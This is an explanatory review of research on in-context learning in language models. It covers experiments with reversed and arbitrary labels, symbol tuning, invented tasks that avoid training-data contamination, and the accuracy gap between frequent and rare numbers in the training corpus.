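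These thresholds apply to the models of the time. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights that can classify sentences with arbitrary labels, and traced this ability to particular attention heads. Pan and colleagues had found little sign of this ability in models of that size.

### Reversed labels and the size of the model

The model's prior doesn't help with abstract labels, and it interferes with reversed ones. Lu and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels on six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations for each label, but still scored answers against the original labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with every label reversed. If it had applied the reversed mapping as accurately as the correct one, it would have scored 9.7%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels.

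Smaller models lost little accuracy and often stayed above 50% even when every label in the examples was wrong. The accuracy of models in the original GPT-3 family could fall to about 50% but not clearly below it, so the reversed labels cancelled the prior without replacing it. Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the prior emerges with scale.

But their use of "small" is a little circular. They count the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as small because it behaved like the small models, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Comparisons within a family such as PaLM are better evidence, because the training is the same and only the size differs. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, a follow-up from 2024, also found that reversed labels sway larger models more easily. It used 1,000 test prompts per dataset, compared with 100 for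 Lu and colleagues, and the trend held with and without instruction tuning.

Kossen and colleagues dispute both halves of the claim. They found that small models do change their predictions when the labels are reversed, and that large ones don't fully override the prior. With the reversed answer scored as correct, accuracy rose well above chance. But the models remained less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing this gap. Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped at first but then made no further difference.

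When the labels were the letters A and B, it didn't matter which letter stood for praise. The models learned these labels more slowly than the ordinary ones and faster than the reversed ones, as one would expect if the prior helps with ordinary labels, has no effect on A and B, and interferes with reversed labels.

Kossen and colleagues conclude that no amount of evidence in the prompt can remove the influence of pre-training. This is not settled, because their models could not fit more demonstrations in the prompt.

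​ What levelled off was also mainly the models' confidence, and a model can follow a rule correctly while being less sure of it.

They also found that the order of the demonstrations matters. When they gave the models a run of demonstrations with correct labels and an equal run with reversed ones, predictions leaned towards whichever mapping came last. Experimenters who mix correct and reversed labels should therefore shuffle them, or a preference for recent examples will look like a preference for one of the mappings.

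### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Training after pre-training can change how much a model relies on its prior and how much on the prompt. Lu and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points, so tuning had improved its ability to learn which label goes with which input. With every label reversed, PaLM's accuracy on the ordinary answers fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened both the ability to learn new labels and the prior, but the prior more.

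This probably depends on how the tuning is done. The model that followed reversed labels so well, text-davinci-002, belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT family, which was also instruction-tuned. Lu and colleagues left that family out of the comparison because they couldn't tell what else distinguished it from GPT-3. We can infer little about a base model from how a chat assistant built on it handles reversed labels.

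Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to train models to use the pairs directly. They argue that a model has little need for the demonstrations in ordinary instruction tuning, because the instruction and the label names already reveal the task. So they fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters, from a pool of about 30,000. They then tested it on 11 other datasets, where guessing would score 42.4%, with symbols that weren't used in tuning.

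| Flan-PaLM size | Instructions and ordinary labels, before and after tuning | No instructions, arbitrary labels, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9%, 57.6% | 44.2%, 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3%, 75.5% | 50.5%, 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2%, 84.4% | 58.1%, 63.6% |

The gains occur mostly where the demonstrations are the only source of information. The smallest model improved there but did worse on ordinary prompts, possibly because the tuning had overwritten some of its prior knowledge.

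A fairly short round of symbol tuning also made models better at following reversed labels, although the tuning data contained none. With the reversed answers counted as right, average accuracy rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model, 33.7 for the middle one and 34.0 for the largest. Before tuning, the models scored far below chance, which means they were sticking to the labels' ordinary meanings. Tuning weakened this tendency, but average accuracy was still not significantly above chance, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. On some datasets, though, the models clearly followed the reversed labels.

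*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) contains a similar result for a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. With "yes" and "no" swapped, prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning on the task did significantly better.

### Reversed labels in recent models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot learn reversed labels from a prompt. The headline evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions. But the rate is zero by definition. Write y\* for the true label of an input, φ(y\*) for the reversed label and f for the model's answer. The override rate is the probability that

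f = y\* and f = φ(y\*).

Reversal changes every label, so y\* and φ(y\*) always differ, and no answer can equal both. A model that had learned the reversed mapping perfectly would score zero too.

The paper's other measures are more useful. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly with no demonstrations. After eight reversed demonstrations, it gave the ordinary answer 47.4% of the time and the reversed answer the remaining 52.6%, so the prompt had shifted it about halfway to the new mapping. On sentiment tasks, a single reversed demonstration lowered accuracy on the ordinary labels by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar did not test more than eight.

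The claim that such models become incoherent has better support from the task of sorting news by topic, which has more than two labels. The model gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the demonstrated label 20.8% of the time, so about 35% of its answers matched neither. However, each prompt began with an instruction to classify the text in the ordinary way and then gave examples that contradicted that instruction.

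Other results suggest that small models are more flexible than this. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested improved as it was given more reversed demonstrations, including some models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights. Improvement alone is weak evidence of flexibility, because a model with a good prior gets most of the reversed answers wrong at first. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues gave the same Llama model up to 128 demonstrations. Their main experiments used demonstrations that answered yes-or-no questions in a particular persona, and the model's behaviour changed slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off. If reversed labels work in the same way, eight demonstrations may have been too few for Krishna Kumar's models to switch.

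The most informative test of current models comes from chemistry. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone, 2026) tests models on classifying peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, by properties such as whether they assemble into larger structures. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma-4 31B, along with two "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. Each prompt contained 120 to 328 labelled peptides. To corrupt the labels, Zhao and colleagues swapped them in the two-label tasks and replaced each label with the next one in the three-label tasks.

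The score was F1 averaged over the labels and measured against the true labels. Across the five models and five tasks, it averaged about 0.63 with correct labels, 0.41 with no examples and 0.20 with wrong labels. Scores were lower with wrong labels than with no examples in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and task, including all 15 that involved an ordinary language model. If the examples had only indicated the task, the models should have done at least as well with wrong labels as with no examples. GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the self-assembly task fell by 0.693 from at least 0.82, so it must have got most of the answers backwards.

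The peptide results are weak evidence that current models would reverse how they classify film reviews as readily. The models' scores without examples suggest that they had only a weak prior about peptides for the examples to override. The test sets were also small, with 31 to 81 peptides each.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the models were using the labels and not only the similarity between peptides. They are right, but a model could use both by finding the most similar peptide in the prompt and copying its label. Its answers would also flip when the labels are reversed. Such a model would be learning from the pairs in Pan and colleagues' sense, without learning a general rule about what makes a peptide assemble.

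## Set a task the training data cannot contain

New labels leave most of a task unchanged, so the model may still rely mostly on what it learned in pre-training. A stricter test uses a task the model cannot have seen before, with answers it cannot have memorized.

Published benchmarks rarely meet that condition, because their questions end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of contamination levels between 1% and 45% across widely used benchmarks. It also cites work which found that, when demonstrations beat a zero-shot prompt, accuracy correlated very strongly with memorisation.

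### What can be new about a task

An experimenter can change the numbers in a question, its symbols, one of its conventions, or the whole rule.

| What changes | Example | What pre-training could still supply |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | 24 × 42 becomes 3,718 × 42 | The whole method |
| The symbols | "24 # 42" has the answer 1008 | The rule, once the model has worked out what "#" means |
| A convention | In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63 | The method, except that one carries at nine instead of ten |
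| The rule | 01101000 becomes 11101001 (reverse the string, then flip every digit) | The simple operations that make up the rule |

If a question uses new numbers, the model can't have memorized the answer, but it may still use a method it learned in training. It also has little to learn from the demonstrations, because the wording of the question still shows what the task is. If the question uses new symbols or a new rule without explanation, the model has to infer part of the task from the demonstrations.

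### A definition of learning, and nine tasks

Whether success on such a task counts as learning depends on the definition. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, starts from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard framework in the theory of machine learning. Let c be the true rule and f the learner's version of it. The learner sees labelled examples from some distribution P, meaning a particular mix of inputs. It has learned c if, for a new set of inputs E from any other distribution Q,

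Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where error(f, E) is the share of inputs in E that f gets wrong, and ε and δ are both below one half. In words, the learner probably makes few mistakes, whatever the mix of inputs.

The definition doesn't specify how the learner stores what it has learned, so a model with fixed weights and some examples in its prompt qualifies as a learner. Experiments have to show which tasks it learns. The argument is sound but doesn't establish much, because a program that finds the most similar example and copies its label would qualify too. The definition is stricter than ordinary PAC learning, in which the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a model could fail de Wynter's version and still have learned the task in the usual sense.

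In an earlier PAC analysis, *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that pre-training text is a mixture of hidden tasks and proved that a model can efficiently learn those tasks from a prompt. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Their proof doesn't cover tasks outside the mixture, the case that invented tasks are meant to test.

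De Wynter also derives a prediction about instructions. For an instruction p, examples e₁ to eₖ and an answer Y,

Pr[Y | p, e₁, …, eₖ] ∝ Pr[p | Y] × Pr[e₁ | Y] × … × Pr[eₖ | Y] × Pr[Y].

The instruction contributes one factor and the examples contribute k, so the wording of the instruction should matter less as examples accumulate. (The product treats the examples as independent once the answer is fixed, which is a simplification.)

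De Wynter gave nine tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, using up to 100 examples per prompt and collecting 1.89 million test predictions per model. Random generators produced the inputs, which contained as little ordinary language as possible. As a further guard against memorisation, de Wynter made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%. The table gives results for six of the tasks.

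| Task | Average across models, best prompt | Best model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Do these additions and removals produce this string? | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Is the second half the reverse of the first? | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Does this route solve the maze? | 63% | 70% | not tested |
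| What balance is left in the vending machine? | 16% | 20% | not tested |

Guessing would score about 50% on every task here except the last. Average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 examples, many more than a typical few-shot prompt contains. The conventional methods reached their competitive scores after training on 2,000 examples, at least twenty times as many as the language models had in their prompts.

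The prediction about instructions held up. When de Wynter replaced the instruction with random words, accuracy started low but approached that of normal prompts as the number of examples increased. The examples must have conveyed the task, since the instruction could not. This does not prove that the models learned a new rule. Checking whether a count is even and checking whether a string is reversed are textbook exercises, so only the strings were new, and the models may have recognised the exercise.

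De Wynter then tested inputs that differed increasingly from the examples. Accuracy fell, and it fell about three times as steeply with prompts that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning as with most others. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because the models pick up regularities in the particular examples. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the slope for step-by-step prompts averaged −1.4 with a standard deviation of 1.9. The experiments also left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but to remain inconsistent from task to task.

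### Patterns made of random words

Niu and colleagues removed almost all familiar content. In their simplest task, a random sequence of words appears twice in the prompt, and the model has to complete the second occurrence. Ten words drawn from a list of 10,000 can form 10⁴⁰ sequences, far more than any training text could hold. In Pythia, an open family of base models, the models with at least 410 million weights got at least 93% right. The smallest, with 14 million, got at most 3% right.

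Models did much worse on slightly harder patterns. When Niu and colleagues inserted ten unrelated words into each occurrence, the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, each demonstration listed four random words and then repeated the one in a fixed position. The same model scored 77.8% when this was the first word and 90.1% when it was the last, but only 22.4% and 29.7% for the two in the middle, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among the four. Llama 3.1 8B did only a little better on the middle positions, with 40.0% and 33.8%.

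Even plain copying got worse when the sequences contained rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from a token's position in the model's vocabulary, and for the largest Pythia the correlation between this position and accuracy was −0.76. Such a strong correlation means that accuracy declined consistently, though not necessarily by much. They conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a symbolic algorithm that works on any token. Both conclusions seem right for copying, but ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so pre-training gives a model plenty of practice at copying even if it never contains these sequences.

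### Rules outside the training data

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, came closer to testing models on a new rule. Each of their 100 rules used one or two simple operations, such as reversing or shifting, to turn one string of eight binary digits into another. In every trial they replaced 0 and 1 with randomly chosen digits, so the symbols carried no fixed meaning. Each time the number of demonstrations doubled, the accuracy of Qwen3 language models rose by about the same amount.

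The accuracy of Evo2, a model trained on DNA sequences, did the same. Its training data contained no programming textbooks, so it can't have learned these rules from a description. But it did best at copying and at small local changes, and genomes are full of repeated sequences, so familiar patterns may have helped it too.

Other experiments show what a model does when the task matches nothing in its training. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on one kind of mathematical function (linear, quadratic or a small neural network), then prompted them with examples of the other kinds. A model trained on linear functions fitted the best linear function it could to quadratic examples. With more examples, its error approached that of an ordinary linear model fitted to the same data.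 Models trained on several kinds of function tended to select whichever kind gave the lowest error.

This is a very pure form of task recognition, but the experiment almost guarantees it, because training a network only on linear functions gives it no pressure to learn anything else. Breslow and colleagues argue that networks trained specifically to learn from examples generalise poorly beyond their training, and that they are fundamentally different from models that acquire the ability from ordinary text.

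Wang and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3-8B too. They assigned each word to one of ten labels by applying a random linear rule to the vector that represents the word inside the model. With up to 1,000 examples, Llama's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, although it was much higher when the model could look up the same word earlier in the prompt. The rule doesn't correspond to any property of words that anyone would write down. Llama's failure shows that it can't learn every rule from examples, but it may still be able to learn some new ones.

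Their small models could also use labels they had never seen, but only if the underlying function was familiar. Success with labels such as "foo" and "bar" may likewise depend on the task being familiar.

### Symbols with no fixed meaning

In an intermediate case, the rule is familiar and only the symbols are new. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this case with finite groups in *In-Context Algebra*. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, subject to a few laws. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

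They wrote the elements as arbitrary symbols and gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence. A prompt is a list of equations such as "dc = c", followed by an unfinished one such as "dp =". Because d leaves c unchanged, it must leave every element unchanged, just as adding twelve hours leaves any time on a clock face unchanged. The answer is therefore p, even if no other equation in the prompt contains d.

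A small network trained on such sequences became almost perfect at completing them. With 200 equations in the prompt, the network could answer about 90% of the questions by copying an earlier equation, so Todd and colleagues also tested equations that appeared nowhere else in the prompt, in either order. Accuracy was still nearly perfect, as it was on eight-element groups that the network had not trained on. It fell to about 60% when the network had to chain several equations together.

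The network's accuracy collapsed on magmas, which are sets with an operation that need not obey the laws of groups. So the network got the meanings of the symbols from the prompt but relied on laws it had learned in training. Todd and colleagues trained it only on this kind of problem, so their result shows that the architecture can support such reasoning, but doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text will acquire it.

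### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested how far a large language model's skill depends on the usual version of a task by changing one convention and keeping the method the same. One of their tasks was two-digit addition in bases other than ten. GPT-4, prompted to think step by step and given demonstrations with worked steps, got the following percentages of sums right.

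| Base | No demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 79.7 | 88.4 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 68.4 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 88.7 |

Misunderstanding the instruction can explain only some of the errors. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the next number after a given one in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. Without demonstrations, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer.

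In base 8, a single demonstration was nearly enough, so GPT-4 seems to have recognized a procedure it already had. In base 9, its accuracy rose by 40 points from one demonstration to sixteen, whereas forty-nine extra demonstrations had added 1.8 points to GPT-3's multiplication score. This steady rise is better evidence of learning from the prompt, although it could also come from practice at a procedure GPT-4 had already partly learned.

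Later models still have difficulty with unusual bases. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion weights, on arithmetic with numbers of one to ten digits. The prompts explained how to carry but gave no demonstrations. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once in 32 attempts. In base-7 multiplication, the models left an average of 40% of problems unsolved after 32 attempts. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model left 6% unsolved with three-digit numbers and 74% with four-digit ones.

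These figures measure how well a model follows a stated rule, not how well it learns one from examples. Length is also part of the problem, because long multiplication takes many steps and Liu and colleagues limited each answer to 10,240 tokens.

Altered facts cause similar losses. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, a 2026 benchmark, models answer questions from tables whose contents contradict the real world. GPT-5.4-Mini answered 90.2% of questions correctly with the original tables and 79.9% with the altered ones. It made no mistakes in either version when the answer was in a single cell. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 58.1%, perhaps because at each extra step it could use a remembered fact instead of the one in the table.

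### Familiar questions with changed numbers

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 school word problems from GSM8K and replaced the numbers with random ones from ranges of up to ten million. For example, a dance teacher's five classes a day might become 3,124,213. Larger numbers cause more arithmetic errors, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each wrong solution as a program and ran it. If the program gave the right answer, the reasoning was sound and only the calculation was wrong.

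Reasoning errors still became more common, though the steps stayed the same. Between the smallest and largest numbers, the rate of these errors rose by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, by about 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and hardly at all for GPT-4o. Shrestha and colleagues also found signs of contamination. Gemma 2 2B's rate of reasoning errors rose by 6 points when they replaced the original numbers with others of the same length. But two models did 2 points better on the changed numbers, and with only 100 original problems, small differences like these may be noise.

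Results for competition problems vary just as widely. In *VAR-MATH*, a 2025 benchmark that changes the numbers in such problems, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B's score on a 2023 competition fell by 38.5%, while Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's fell by 2.6%.

By late 2026, AI systems had also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core algorithm for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Recall of stored answers therefore cannot explain everything models can do. This result is not evidence about short few-shot prompts, however, because solving such problems does not depend on learning a rule from a few demonstrations.

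### When the training data is secret

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for a test question. Invented tasks avoid this problem if a program generates new questions for each test. A fixed list loses its value once someone publishes it, because later models may train on it. Randomising the symbols in every trial, as Breslow and colleagues did, gives further protection.

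Newly written questions can still follow a rule that appeared in the training data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 is not new and that they can't know how often GPT-4's pre-training data included any of their altered conditions. If it included them often, GPT-4's accuracy would overstate its ability to handle conditions it has not seen. A benchmark made of binary strings may likewise resemble thousands of existing programming exercises.

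The opposite mistake is to blame unfamiliarity for a drop in performance that comes from difficulty. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a model that converts to base 10 and back has extra steps to get wrong. Changing a problem's numbers also modifies its mathematical constraints, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly criticizes the MATH-Perturb benchmark because its harder variants are no longer equivalent to the original problems. It also reports that frontier models were largely unaffected when *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* altered only the text of competition problems.

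*VAR-MATH* changed the numbers in problems from AIME 2025, a competition held months after the release of Qwen2.5-32B, and the model's score fell by 21.2%. The model could not have memorised those problems, so the drop must have another cause, such as harder numbers or inconsistent reasoning.

Adding demonstrations can help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's accuracy without demonstrations was 60 percentage points lower in base 9 than in base 10. With sixteen demonstrations, the gap shrank to 12 points. The sums were no easier, so the greater difficulty of base 9 probably accounts for at most 12 of the original 60 points.

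## Count terms in the training data and measure the accuracy gap

When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often each number occurs in it and check whether the model does better on questions with common numbers. This is an alternative to using invented tasks, which are meant to rule out answers learned from the training data. Razeghi and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J and two smaller open models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-Neo 1.3B. All three were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so outsiders couldn't run the same test on GPT-3.

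### From the corpus to the questions

Razeghi and colleagues first split the Pile's text at spaces and counted every whole number with fewer than seven digits. They also counted how often two or three terms occurred within five words of each other. Order didn't matter, so "23" near "18" and "18" near "23" added to the same count.

For the arithmetic questions, the researchers took first numbers that were below 100 and among the 200 most frequent, and paired each with the numbers from 1 to 50. About 100 first numbers qualified, which gave 5,000 questions for each operation. The researchers chose common numbers because they expected the models to represent these fairly reliably. Even the "rare" numbers in the experiment occurred millions of times in the Pile.

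A typical question was "Q: What is 23 times 18? A:", which the model had to continue with 414. The prompt began with 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations in the same form. Razeghi and colleagues drew these at random from the pool of questions, tested the model on the rest, and averaged the results over five random draws.

They then worked out the model's accuracy for each first number, sorted the numbers by how often they occurred, and calculated the performance gap:

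Δ = Acc(top 10%) − Acc(bottom 10%).

With about 100 first numbers, the accuracy gap compares the ten most frequent with the ten least frequent. Razeghi and colleagues calculated three versions of the gap, based on how often the first number appears, how often both numbers appear together, and how often the first number appears with the answer. For 23 × 18, these are the counts of 23, of 23 near 18, and of 23 near 414.

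### Results for common and rare numbers

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent, then the accuracy gap in percentage points based on how often the first number appears in the training data. In the "hidden" tasks, the symbol "#" replaces "times" or "plus".

| Demonstrations | Multiplication | Addition | Hidden multiplication | Hidden addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4, gap 18.0 | 1.6, gap 8.4 | not tested | not tested |
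| 2 | 35.9, gap 77.6 | 88.2, gap 16.8 | 3.1, gap 14.1 | 7.8, gap 18.1 |
| 4 | 39.2, gap 70.8 | 91.4, gap 15.0 | 5.7, gap 20.9 | 9.8, gap 24.8 |
| 8 | 42.9, gap 74.6 | 89.6, gap 16.3 | 9.4, gap 31.3 | 19.8, gap 31.0 |
| 16 | 40.9, gap 73.3 | 88.6, gap 16.4 | 11.0, gap 39.6 | 26.2, gap 38.5 |

When the question named the operation, two demonstrations raised accuracy on addition from 1.6% to 88.2%, and fourteen more added only 0.4 points. GPT-3's scores followed the same pattern, which is consistent with task recognition.

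But even when the model recognised the task, its accuracy varied widely between numbers. A gap of 77.6 points in multiplication means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of questions right for the ten most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% for the ten least frequent. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between questions with 24 and questions with 23.

All these numbers appeared millions of times in GPT-J's training data, so the model's errors on the rarer ones can't be due to never having seen them. It may have lacked particular products, such as 23 × 18 = 414. The gap based on the first number and the answer together was even larger, at 89.9 points with two demonstrations, which would fit with the model having partly memorised its times tables. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the version based on the first number alone averages each number over 50 partners,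 easy and hard, while the other versions sort individual pairs and so can separate easy questions from hard ones more cleanly.

Razeghi and colleagues also tested seven conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes. They counted how often the number appeared near the unit in the training data, for example "24" near "hours". The arithmetic should be simpler because the multiplier for each conversion never changes. Yet with sixteen demonstrations, GPT-J scored 58.4% on minutes to seconds with a gap of 82.7 points, and 56.7% on years to months with a gap of 58.7. Each conversion had at most 100 questions, so each tenth contained about ten. For weeks to days, accuracy stayed at about 28% while the gap fell from 70.6 points with eight demonstrations to 22.1 with sixteen, which is probably noise given so few questions.

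Converting decades to years was the exception. GPT-J scored 76.5% with two demonstrations and had a gap of 38.8 points, but by eight demonstrations it scored 99.6% and the gap had vanished. The model only has to add a zero to the end of the number, and Razeghi and colleagues think it may have learned this rule in a general form. They also say they may have counted the wrong terms for this task.

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused any of these gaps, and common numbers also tend to be small and easy to calculate with. They argue that nobody should claim a model can reason until its accuracy holds up on rarer terms. They think a gap of zero might be necessary for such a claim but would not be sufficient. Brown and colleagues had searched GPT-3's training data for whole arithmetic problems and found very few. Razeghi and colleagues point out that such a search would miss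 an effect that shows up in counts of single numbers.

### When the model has to work out the operation

The hidden tasks are the most relevant to in-context learning, because the model has to identify the operation from the demonstrations and then carry it out. The format comes from an evaluation of Microsoft's Megatron-Turing model and resembles the test with a made-up operation that a LessWrong commenter sketched earlier for GPT-3.

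With sixteen demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy on addition fell from 88.6% to 26.2% when "#" replaced "plus". The model could do most of these sums, so most of its errors with "#" must have come from failing to identify the operation or apply it consistently. Razeghi and colleagues conclude that it was unable to infer the operation and may have been matching patterns from pre-training. "Unable" seems too strong, because guessing among possible sums would score far below 26%. Accuracy with "#" also kept rising as demonstrations were added, as it did for GPT-4 in base 9, whereas with "plus" it levelled off after two.

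A simple model of the task shows what is odd about the gap. Suppose GPT-J identifies the operation with the same probability r whatever the numbers are, and then calculates as well as it does with "plus". Both its accuracy and its gap should then shrink by the same factor:

hidden accuracy = r × ordinary accuracy,

hidden gap = r × ordinary gap.

For addition with sixteen demonstrations, r is 26.2/88.6, or about 0.30, which predicts a hidden gap of about 5 points. The measured gap was 38.5 points. For multiplication, r is about 0.27 and the predicted gap is about 20 points, but the measured gap was 39.6 points.

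GPT-J was much more accurate at the hidden operation when the numbers were common, and its advantage with common numbers in ordinary arithmetic is too small to explain the gap. The demonstrations can't explain it either, because Razeghi and colleagues drew them at random, so questions with common and rare numbers followed the same kinds of examples. If GPT-J had identified the operation as addition before processing the question, it should have added 23 about as reliably as 24.

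The demonstrations may instead have made addition only somewhat more likely. That could be enough for the model to answer a sum it knows very well, such as 10 + 5, but not one it knows less well. The word "plus" is a strong enough cue for nearly all sums. On this view, recognising a task is a matter of degree, and how much evidence a model needs depends on the question. Another possible explanation is that small numbers offer shortcuts. For example, a model can answer "1 # 37" by giving the number after 37, without applying a general rule for addition.

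The wrong answers would help to decide between these explanations, because they would show how often GPT-J multiplied when the demonstrations showed addition.

### The largest possible gap

The performance gap has a limit that depends on average accuracy. Write m for the mean accuracy over all terms, as a fraction, and give every term equal weight. The most frequent tenth of terms contributes a tenth of its own accuracy to m, and no other term can contribute less than zero. So

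Acc(top 10%) / 10 ≤ m,

which means that the top tenth's accuracy is at most 10m, and the gap can't be larger than that. The same argument applies to errors. The bottom tenth's error rate is at most 10(1 − m), and the gap can't exceed that error rate even if the top tenth is perfect. Together,

Δ ≤ min(1, 10m, 10(1 − m)).

A gap of 100 points is possible only when mean accuracy is between 10% and 90%. The table compares the limit with some of GPT-J's results.

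| Task | Demonstrations | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 1.6% | 16 | 8.4 |
| Hidden multiplication | 2 | 3.1% | 31 | 14.1 |
| Hidden multiplication | 4 | 5.7% | 57 | 20.9 |
| Hidden multiplication | 16 | 11.0% | 100 | 39.6 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 100 | 77.6 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 100 | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 4 | 96.7% | 33 | 2.9 |
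| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 4 | 0.0 |

In four of the time conversions, the measured gap equaled the limit. Without demonstrations, GPT-J answered one question in a hundred correctly on each of days to hours, weeks to days, months to weeks and years to months. Each time, that question was among the ten with the highest counts of number, unit and answer together, so one correct answer produced the whole 10-point gap by that measure.

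Razeghi and colleagues note that the gap usually grew with more demonstrations, and take this as a further sign that pre-training patterns were guiding the answers. But a model that gets 3% of questions right has little room for a gap, and a larger one becomes possible as accuracy rises. If extra demonstrations had multiplied the accuracy for every number by the same factor, the gap would have grown by that factor too, although common numbers had gained no relative advantage. Between two and sixteen demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy on hidden addition grew 3.4-fold, while the gap grew only 2.1-fold. For hidden multiplication, the figures were 3.5 and 2.8. The gap therefore shrank relative to average accuracy, which means GPT-J's correct answers became slightly less concentrated on common numbers.

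The same caution applies when comparing models of different sizes. The smaller GPT-Neo models had much smaller gaps than GPT-J, but they were also much less accurate. Their few correct answers were still mostly on problems with common numbers.

This objection does not apply to the multiplication result. At 35.9% accuracy, the gap could have been anywhere from zero to 100 points, and it was 77.6. A few other increases are also hard to explain this way. In ordinary addition, the gap based on the first number and the answer rose from 21.9 points with two demonstrations to 31.0 with sixteen, although accuracy hardly changed. For converting months to weeks, the gap rose from 8.5 to 43.4 points as accuracy rose from 30.1% to 84.5%, and the limit was 100 points at both accuracies.

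At the other extreme, the near-zero gap for converting decades to years gives no information beyond the accuracy figure. A model that gets 99.6% of questions right can't have a gap of more than 4 points, whatever rule it uses.

Anyone who uses the measure should therefore report the accuracy of both tenths, not only the difference between them, and allow for chance. If accuracy varied between numbers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between two groups of ten numbers would have a standard error of about 9 points. A simple check is to shuffle the counts among the numbers many times and see how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears. The measure also ignores the middle 80% of terms, which a regression of accuracy on frequency would use.

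### Counting with today's tools

To count terms, Razeghi and colleagues had to process the whole Pile on rented machines. Much of this counting now takes a fraction of a second with infini-gram, a search engine for training data that uses an index called a suffix array (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024, *Infini-gram*).

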